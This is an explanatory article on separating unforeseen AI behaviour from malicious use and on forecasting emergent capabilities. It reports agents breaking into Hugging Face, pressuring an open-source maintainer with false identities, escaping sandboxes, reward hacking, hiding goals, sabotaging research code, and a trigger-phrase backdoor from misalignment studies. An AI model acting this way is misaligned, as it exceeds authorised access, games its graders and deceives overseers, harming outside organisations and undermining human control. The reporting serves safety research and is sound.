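# Rapid AI progress: telling unpredictability from malicious use, and what each calls for

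## What unpredictable and malicious mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do harm because someone used it maliciously or because it did something nobody wanted. Investigators, regulators and AI companies have to tell these causes apart, since a measure that stops a fraudster will not necessarily fix a faulty product. This became harder once companies began to run AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to act over many steps. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, the traces it leaves may look the same whether someone directed the break-in or nobody intended it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in by an agent without knowing whose model was behind it (Help Net Security, *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent*, 2026). Within a week, OpenAI said that its own models had done it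 during an internal test (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face*, 2026).

A model's developer is the organisation that trains it. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its task. One company can be both, as OpenAI was in that test. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that developers and operators use to stop a model from doing harm or helping someone else do it.

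A capability is what an AI system can do when given a task and suitable tools. Its behaviour is what it does in a given situation, which depends on more than its capabilities. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and some safeguards off. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Even with a perfect measurement of the agents' hacking skill, the institute could not have predicted which runs would involve unauthorised activity, or how many.

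### Unpredictable to whom, and when

Whether something was unpredictable depends on who was forecasting, on what date, and in how much detail.

An event was unforeseen if the people whose job was to forecast it or test for it gave it a low probability or none at all. Investigators should look at those people's expectations because an intrusion nearly always surprises the company that suffers it, and somebody on the internet has probably predicted it. An unforeseen event may still have been foreseeable. If a developer's testers never asked whether an agent might leave its test environment, its escape was unforeseen, but the developer may still deserve blame for not asking.

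Whether an incident was unpredictable depends partly on when it happened, because warnings accumulate. In July 2026 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that an autonomous break-in might be the first of its kind. On October 16 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two other US agencies told organisations that train or test highly capable agents to expect them to find and exploit misconfigurations often, and to build their controls accordingly, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports. If an agent gets out through a badly configured test environment after that date, its operator will struggle to claim that the escape was unpredictable.

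That warning is general, though, and doesn't specify which misconfiguration an agent will find or what the agent will do once it gets through. Forecasts of AI progress are often general in the same way. Some forecasters extrapolate the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate (or another stated rate). They could be right that agents will soon manage a full day's work and still have no idea whether the first serious trouble will come from fraud or from an agent that deletes a customer database. So an event can be widely expected in general terms even if nobody predicted its details.

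### What "malicious" describes

"Malicious" describes an intention, so a harm can be malicious whether or not anyone predicted it. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, excluding accidents and incompetent use. They acknowledge that "harmful" is value-laden and keep to cases that most people would recognise as harmful. They also say that misuses can be difficult to foresee, particularly with large general models, which is why they want society to keep monitoring models after release.

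Intent matters even when the damage is the same, because someone who means harm can respond to a defence. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob computes it again, and if the two numbers differ, noise has corrupted the text. Now suppose that Eve alters the message on purpose. Unlike noise, she can compute a new checksum for her version, so Bob's check passes. To catch her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key Eve does not have, even if her change is identical to one caused by noise.

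Some official schemes don't classify AI incidents by intention. In slides from May 2026, NIST proposed one category for attacks on an AI and another for cases in which an AI's misuse or malfunction harms something else. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute is considering separate guidance on each. This division is reasonable for a response team that needs to know which system to repair, but it puts fraud committed with AI in the same category as a chatbot's malfunction. The October document instead covers only "uninstructed" actions, meaning significant acts that an agent takes without direction from its operator or an adversary.

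### Four combinations and a further cause

An event can be foreseen or unforeseen, and either kind can be intended or unintended. "Malfunction" here means harmful behaviour that no one intended, even if every component worked as designed.

| | A person intended the harm | No person intended the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen** | Foreseen misuse: a gang uses a language model to write phishing emails, years after researchers warned of it. | Foreseen malfunction: a chatbot gives a patient wrong medical advice, a weakness its developer knew about. |
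| **Unforeseen** | Unforeseen misuse: a poisoner turns a drug-design model to finding toxins before any tester has thought of it. | Unforeseen malfunction: an agent sitting a test breaks into another company to look for the answers, which no tester had considered. |

The poisoner is hypothetical, but researchers used the technique in 2022. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how they changed a system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, some known and some new. Anybody who tests drug-design models today knows to look for this, so the same crime would now belong one row higher in the table.

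An event can also shift from one category to the other, or belong to both. Lin and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit a predictable flaw in an AI system, and that an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can cause an ordinary crash. Prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, belongs to both categories because a person intends the harm and the agent's excessive trust in what it reads makes the harm possible.

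Some harm fits nowhere in the table. Suppose translation models improve so quickly that a generation of translators loses its income before anyone can retrain. The models translate well, and their customers wanted translations. The loss is a side effect of fast AI progress, with no hostile person or misbehaving system behind it.

### Calling the model malicious

In all of these cases, any intention belongs to a person. Calling the model itself malicious means claiming that it had aims of its own and that harm was one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a model's own aims as a separate source of risk. Alongside malicious use, competitive races and organisational failures, they list "rogue AIs", a risk whose cause they describe as internal. Under "rogue AIs" they discuss proxy gaming, in which a model pushes a flawed objective to an extreme, as well as goal drift, power-seeking and deception.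 Very little of this is malice in the everyday sense. A model that grabs resources because they help with its task can hurt people without wanting to.

Evidence about the people involved does not settle whether the model acted maliciously. ETV Bharat reported that Delangue concluded there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but that conclusion is about the company. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on the test, but as their developer it has an obvious interest in how the story reads. A charge of malice would require more specific evidence, such as a record of the model continuing to do damage, across different tasks, after the damage had stopped helping with the task at hand. Malice would also have to be a more convincing explanation than the more ordinary one, that the model was pursuing an approved goal in a way nobody had approved.

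### Accident, misuse and structure

Analysts were already dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents when Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division covers only the last step before the harm. They kept both categories and added a structural perspective, which focuses on how technology shapes the situation in which people make decisions. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped to turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, they contributed to the war without malfunctioning or being misused.

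Each perspective leads to a different policy question. For misuse, the question is what would have changed a malicious person's motives or incentives, or denied that person access. For an accident, it is whether a more patient, competent or careful engineer would have prevented the harm. A structural analyst suspects that changing any one person's conduct would have barely changed the risk, and so asks what incentives made the dangerous choice attractive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to asking why a slope had become so steep, instead of what set off the avalanche.

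AI might change existing structures. If better data processing let one state track another's missiles and submarines, for example, the second state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Existing structures also shape what people do with AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched that braking off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

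The Uber case makes it hard to treat "structural" as a third category separate from the other two. Nobody wanted the car to hit the victim, so the crash was an accident. Engineers made the decision that allowed it, and career and market pressure explain why. These explanations are all true, and they point to different remedies, from better engineering to regulation and legal liability. The weakness of the structural perspective is that people can almost always find commercial pressure to point to, since few companies operate without it. The perspective is useful in an investigation only when there is evidence that the pressure changed a particular decision, which investigators had in Uber's case.

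### The objection to "accident"

The Uber engineers knew that the brake was off, which makes "accident" an uncomfortable word for what followed. The AI researcher David Krueger objected to the word more generally in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He was writing about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. He expected reckless deployment by people who are mostly a bit selfish and will accept some danger to the world for a large personal benefit. He argued that calling the result an accident absolves them, because the word suggests an unpredictable effect when the risk was obvious and they failed to take it seriously. He thought "misuse" was no better, since it suggests a supervillain and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He later added that he objected mainly to using the two words as a dichotomy.

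Some replies to the post were about what "accident" means in ordinary English. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people often get blamed for accidents. If a driver shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into a shop, the crash is an accident and it is his fault. Rohin Shah wrote that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but he still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think that more careful developers would be enough, when incentives will keep pushing developers towards less caution.

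Byrnes also had an argument that does not depend on the word. If an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the range of human abilities) kills everyone, either the people who switched it on wanted that or they did not, and Byrnes needed some way to say which. In his experience, newcomers assume that talk of AI catastrophe means the deliberate kind, because the unintended kind sounds like science fiction, and they keep assuming it however often he corrects them. Rob Bensinger drew the line by what the developers intended. He counted mixed cases, such as a would-be dictator losing control of his AI, as accidents because the dictator's wishes made no difference to the outcome. Another commenter, zeshen, defended the distinction on the grounds that the two kinds of risk need different remedies, just as safety protocols for prop guns on film sets do not prevent school shootings.

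Krueger's strongest answer was to ask Bensinger whether "intend" means that the developers sought the outcome or merely that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. Elsewhere in the exchange, he wrote that a known side effect is not an accident. Most of the dispute arises because "accident" can imply both that nobody wanted the harm and that nobody foresaw it. Byrnes and Bensinger need only the first claim, and Krueger objects to implying the second. An investigator who asks about foresight and intention separately would classify the case of Krueger's reckless developer as a foreseen malfunction, a label that doesn't excuse the developer.

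As Byrnes himself granted, the dichotomy still does not cover every case. He imagined a war in which each side tells its AGI to win, both systems do what the generals want, and humanity dies in the crossfire. He would call that neither misuse nor an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted a structural perspective for cases like this.

### The order of the judgements

An investigator does best to ask first whether anyone foresaw the capability, and then whether anyone foresaw the behaviour. The evidence consists of forecasts, test results and warnings with dates on them, and it is worth collecting before hindsight distorts people's memories of what they expected. The next question is whether a person directed the act. If someone did, the question about purpose concerns that person's aims; otherwise, it concerns what the system was doing.

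Any count of how often such things happen depends on the answers to the earlier questions. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of a security company, reports that four developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and gives the author's own tally as more than 80. The US agencies treat an act that follows from an injected prompt as instructed, so anyone comparing such totals with the agencies' category first has to establish who directed each act.

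Unpredictable behavior and malicious use call for different remedies. Tighter rules on who may use a model would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, since OpenAI was running them itself. A more secure test environment will not stop a fraudster who has an ordinary paid account.

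## Checking whether a new capability was foreseen

When a model turns out to have a dangerous skill, its developer can appeal to a well-known argument that nobody could have foreseen it. The argument has three premises. First, models' average error falls smoothly as developers train larger models on more data. Second, particular skills do not reliably follow that average, so one model may lack a skill that the next one has. Third, the faster AI progresses, the less time passes between someone noticing a skill and many people, including criminals, using it. If these premises are right, a developer can know that its next model will be better without knowing what it will be able to do, and will have little time to prepare once it finds out.

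### Smooth averages and sudden skills

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers measure its average error with the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues described how the loss falls along a simple curve, known as a scaling law, as model size, data and computing power grow together. The curve holds over several orders of magnitude. They thought this made large models a safer investment, since a company could calculate roughly how much better a bigger model would be before paying for it.

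Individual skills improved more abruptly. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, all versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves.

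Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the phenomenon its usual definition. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper listed dozens of examples. Not every task behaves this way. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the BIG-Bench team, which built a collection of more than 200 tests, proposed separate indicators for steady improvement and for breakthroughs.

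An example from Wei and colleagues shows how experts can get this wrong. On a test of word meaning called Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when it saw a single worked example. The GPT-3 team sensibly suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance without that change, mainly because it was bigger.

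### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model with N parameters gets a single token right with probability p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so that p rises smoothly with N. Suppose also that the answer to a sum is L tokens long and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, which is only roughly true, the model's accuracy is p^L.

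Suppose three models have a probability p of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of getting each token right. Their accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p) for an answer of length L, falls from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The same improvement therefore looks sudden on a plot of accuracy but forms a straight line on a plot of wrong tokens.

The team tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens a person would have to edit, the jumps disappeared. They also generated more test questions and found that small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic got some of the answers right. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. The team also made image models appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a harsh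 enough score.

That is strong evidence that skills don't appear suddenly. If a skill improved gradually on some score, anyone who had plotted that score could have seen the improvement. However, Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved in small models whose accuracy was still close to chance, but they couldn't use this to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise.

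*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, raises another problem. People usually care about the all-or-nothing result, because that is what makes a skill useful, and researchers may find a score that improves smoothly only after they have seen the jump. For example, if hacking into a system takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in about 12% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about 82%.

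There is also evidence that some jumps remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and a second multiple-choice exam, C-Eval, over the course of training. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. All three began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain threshold.

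*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a different kind of jump. Its experiments compared models that differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary starting point for training. On an addition task, the results fell into two clusters, even with a continuous score. So a developer could repeat a training run, changing only the seed, and get a model with a noticeably different ability to add.

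A score that changes smoothly may still be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied how researchers turn a model's raw probabilities into scores on multiple-choice tests. Across five model families and twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely each score tracked the computing power used in training, question by question. On ARC Challenge, a science exam they use as an example, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Only 40% did when the score compared the correct answer with the other options. Converting to accuracy weakened the correlation further, and using the Brier score, which is smooth, did not restore it.

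A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.2 to 0.3, but raises that of a tempting wrong option from 0.1 to 0.4. It now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct option a higher probability than before. Anyone forecasting the score has to forecast both probabilities, and scaling laws for the loss don't predict those of the wrong options.

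So particular skills do not reliably follow the average, but for the tasks that researchers have studied closely, there were often signs of a skill before it appeared.

### Forecasts from 2026

After debating past jumps, researchers began trying to predict results in advance. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how high a score developers can expect to reach with a given amount of computing power. They collected results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others, covering releases from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. For each level of computing power, they estimated the score that 98% of models would not exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve to models from one period, then checked it against models from the next.

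On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The clearest exception was difficult mathematics, where newer models kept beating the old limit. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on the mathematics test rose from 3% at the start of the data to about 94% by the end, and the limit on a harder version of MMLU rose from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who relied on model size alone would have missed almost all of the progress in mathematics.

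The stable results come from limited tests. Most of the periods were only three months long, and the team checked the curves only where the older and newer models overlapped in computing power. The results therefore help a developer predict how another model of familiar size will perform, but they are much less useful for one that is ten times larger. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a new training method could raise the whole curve. The curve was only modestly more accurate than a crude guess. Its average calibration error on later models was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a flat line that ignored computing power.

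In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how a model would perform at the end of its training. They gave the half-trained model an expert's worked solution and measured how well it predicted each next token. A model may be able to predict the next step in a correct solution before it can solve the problem itself, so this measure can reveal progress while the test score is still no better than guessing.

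They applied the method to OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps to forecast its accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps. The average error was 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.059 for a forecast based on the loss and 0.055 for one based on computing power. On the OpenBookQA benchmark, however, the method was off by 0.069, while the forecast based on computing power was almost exactly right.

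These forecasts all concern one model of one size, and Patel and colleagues did not test the method on agents. The method also requires worked solutions. A developer worried about a particular kind of hacking could write some and track the model's progress, but the method can't be used to forecast a skill that nobody has thought to look for.

The boldest claim comes from Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Howe worked alone with a single consumer graphics card and pre-registered his forecasts, committing to them publicly before he ran the experiments. He kept the record in his own code repository, so no outside body held it. He studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by looking back at what came next the last time. Researchers already knew that a specific component, which looks back at the previous token, tends to form in a model before induction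 appears.

Howe trained 30 tiny models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. To measure false alarms, he trained 15 more that could not learn induction, because he had removed either all repetition from the language or a layer from the model. When the early component formed predicted the order in which the 30 models acquired induction almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the loss got the order right equally often, but its median warning was 50 steps, when the models were already acquiring the skill. None of the 15 models that could not learn induction set off the alarm.

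He then applied the rule unchanged to new models. Its predicted interval contained the true time for all 10 models with a different width and less repetition, and for 9 of the 10 trained on a different language.

Howe also looked for cases where his rule failed, and found two. In a language he designed so that the early component was useful for other reasons, the rule gave a false alarm in all 10 models that could never learn induction. He fixed this by also requiring an early sign of the skill in the model's behaviour. The second failure came when he halved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and the gap between warning and skill more than doubled. He replaced the fixed 975 steps with a proportional rule, in which induction arrives at about 1.19 times the training step of the warning, and this worked for all 5 new models.

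This is good evidence that sudden emergence can be predictable, at least in a model small enough to train at home. As Howe explains, it is still far from a forecast that a frontier developer could use. Nobody knows the internal precursor of most dangerous skills. A frontier developer also trains only one large model, so it doesn't have 30 models from which to learn the normal gap, or blocked copies on which to count false alarms. Howe's result covers a single skill, and other researchers have not yet repeated it.

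Small experiments can also mislead simply because they try too few training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, estimated scaling laws from models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see a scaling law. They needed 256 to get an accurate one, because small models are very sensitive to their settings. They also warn that small errors grow when extrapolated to large models, and cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. So without careful work, a developer can easily miss even the smooth fall in average error. If a developer says it saw no warning in its small experiments, an investigator should ask how many combinations of settings it tried.

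### How much warning time is left

The premise about time is easier to test with a growth rate. If the time horizon is H0 at the start and doubles every d days, then after t days it is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, a time horizon of 60 minutes in its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A forecaster who assumed that the time horizon doubles every 207 days, close to the seven-month average since 2019, would have predicted about 3.2 hours for the newer model (1 hour × 2^(346/207)), but METR measured about 12 hours.

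The two measurements are not strictly comparable, because METR corrected its method in March 2026 and lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. But an adjustment of that size can't explain a result nearly four times the forecast. Between these two models, the time horizon doubled about every 97 days.

METR's estimate for the period since 2024, published in January 2026, was 89 days. At that rate, the forecast would have been almost 15 hours, which is too high but much closer. Holding a forecaster in early 2025 to this number would be unfair, since METR calculated it after seeing most of the growth it describes.

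Forecasts based on the two doubling times soon diverge. After t days, they differ by a factor of 2^(t/89 − t/207), which is about 5 after one year and about 26 after two. Starting from 60 minutes, the slower rate leads in two years to tasks that take a person about one and a half working days, while the faster rate leads to tasks that take more than seven working weeks.

The same formula gives the length of the warning. Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, which is 621 days at the slower rate and 267 at the faster one. A regulator that needs a year to write a rule can finish in time only if progress follows the slower rate.

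The calculation supports only part of the premise. It shows that a skill is likely to improve quickly once someone has noticed it. But time horizons measure what models can do in tests at a 50% success rate, and wide use also depends on price, reliability and who has access. A developer can gain some time after a skill appears by restricting the model.

### The forecasting record

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. The UK AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling about every eight months, then shortened its estimate to under five months. In May 2026, its newest results again exceeded the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating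 progress.

Other people expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. When they later graded it, they found that progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace on the predictions they could measure. That was still fast, and a reader who took the scenario as a warning about direction would have done better than one who dismissed it.

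Broad averages have been the easiest to forecast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Someone who had extended the earlier trend would have forecast the index almost correctly, but could still have been badly wrong about models' hacking ability. Ganguli and colleagues described the same pattern in 2022, on a smaller scale.

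AI models are not yet much help with forecasting. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models about scientific advances that happened after their training data ended. All six were close to chance at predicting whether a given advance would happen, and all did worse than a rule of always answering "no". They also tended to predict dates that were too late.

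Given this record, an investigator needs to ask which forecast the responsible people relied on and what probability they gave to the skill in question. If a developer based its plans on the panels that forecast slow progress while its own test results were exceeding those forecasts, the panels may not have predicted the skill, but the developer had reason to expect it.

### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

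Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the obvious case to check, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously.

The company's account is plausible. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one, so a model that gets better at repairing software should get better at attacking it. But the company is describing its own product, and its account doesn't rule out that the model practised most of the steps of an attack on ordinary debugging tasks that nobody labelled as hacking. Outsiders would need to see the training tasks to judge how much of this happened.

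Even if the account is accurate, a by-product can be foreseen. Anthropic knew that it was making a better programmer, and the link between programming and hacking was well known. The UK AI Security Institute had also been reporting that AI models' cyber skills were rising. A general improvement in hacking was therefore foreseeable, though its size may not have been. To show that the size was a surprise, Anthropic would need to produce forecasts written before it tested the model. Whether anyone foresaw how such a capable model would behave when left to work alone is a separate question.

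### How the check goes wrong

Hindsight is the most common problem. Once a skill has appeared, somebody can nearly always find a smooth curve that seems to lead up to it and forget the curves that led nowhere. The 2023 results on arithmetic are a weaker guide to foresight because the researchers already knew which tasks had shown a jump. Howe's list of failed predictions helps guard against this problem. He had expected the early component to form even in models that could not learn induction, but in his first artificial language it did not. Without a dated record, it would have been easy to remember only the successful forecasts.

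An investigator should ask for forecasts that name the skill, the score, the threshold and the date. It also helps to know how many forecasts the same people made. If someone predicts fifty dangerous skills and one of them appears, that is weak evidence that the skill was foreseeable.

A test can also be too easy or too hard to give any warning. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it could only put Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Two models could both pass nearly every task on such a test and still differ enormously in what they can do outside it. When researchers introduce a harder test, the better model seems to have made a sudden leap. On a hard task, small models may all score at chance even if some are much closer to solving it than others. Patel and colleagues developed their method partly for this situation.

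Some skills appear only when the model is prompted in the right way. Wei and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. It beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. A tester who saw no benefit on a small model might have dropped the technique, and one who used only ordinary prompts on a large model would have underestimated what it could do. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic.

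Further training can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues found that after initial training, models were already close to the best achievable scores on tests of knowledge, but well below them on mathematics and on following instructions. A developer that tests for a dangerous skill at that stage may find little of it, then add it during later training aimed at something else. The Google DeepMind paper warns that better tools and later training might turn what looks like steady progress into larger jumps, though it adds that a developer chooses when to introduce them. The developer can therefore test again at that point. Testers who report that a model lacks a skill should also name the tools, prompts and training they used, since their finding holds only under those conditions.

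## Checking whether a system's behaviour was foreseen

Testers can measure a model's skill accurately and still not know when the model will use it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of several of its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they act as their developers and users intend. In one experiment, Anthropic gave eight models ordinary software jobs that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the sealed environment they worked in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs. Claude Mythos 5, a far more capable model, tried in 59%, and its successor Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Ranking the models by hacking skill would not have predicted this order.

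An investigator therefore needs separate evidence about whether anyone foresaw the behaviour. A capability test can fail to reveal the behaviour for at least four reasons. Training may have rewarded cheating. A small amount of bad training may have changed the model's conduct in general. The model may have detected that it was being tested. A capable model may also reach a familiar goal by a route that nobody considered.

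### Training that rewards the score

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the score is only a proxy for the result the developer wants. If a grader checks a program on ten examples, a program that just stores the ten answers scores as well as one that does the calculation. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

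Someone who sees only the scores can't tell the two programs apart. The difference matters later, when a task has no honest solution. A model that has learned to do the work may report that it failed, while one that has learned to get a high score may keep looking for anything that will count as success.

Anthropic looked for signs of this in the training of Mythos 5. An automated classifier flagged about 2% of episodes late in training as ones in which the model recognised a constraint, justified breaking it and then did so. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation, and in another 15.5% it guessed what the answer key contained. The violations were minor and did not become more common during training, so Anthropic thought that its training probably did not directly reward them. The company still suspects that reward hacking is the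 main reason some of its models try to leave their sandboxes more often than others, but it has not confirmed this.

A developer that knows its graders are flawed should expect some cheating. Harming an outsider is a bigger step than cheating on a coding exercise, but experiments suggest that such cheating can lead to such harm.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further. They used 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

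The team's control experiments help to explain the result. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared, even though the code was the same. The insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the effect on its own, and the context of the request seems to have mattered. In another version, the team trained the model to write insecure code only when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and otherwise seemed normal, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could have asked thousands of questions without finding the problem.

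A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases, depending on the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the effect varies between questions. They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. If other researchers can repeat this, developers may be able to tell in advance where to look for misalignment.

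Many developers train models on tasks with flawed graders, though few would train one on insecure code by accident. Anthropic researchers tested the effects of training on such tasks in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat, through extra training documents or its prompt, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse in other situations, although nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide them in about half of its responses. When they had it work on the study's own code, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

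Standard safety training on chat conversations only partly fixed the misalignment. The model behaved well in tests that looked like chats but remained misaligned in some tests where it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did making the safety training more varied. The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated almost every time, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. In both this experiment and the security-class one, the same conduct led to less misalignment when the instructions made it legitimate.

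The researchers had set these models up to go wrong, so the percentages are weak evidence about released products. Anthropic made a more direct comparison in its September assessment. It ran a simplified simulation of the July break-in at Hugging Face on eight of its ordinary models and on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to reward hack. The altered model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and the ordinary models never did. That is good evidence that reward hacking can make such an attack more likely. However, Mythos 5, one of the eight ordinary models, had already attacked real organisations during other tests.

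### Models that recognise tests

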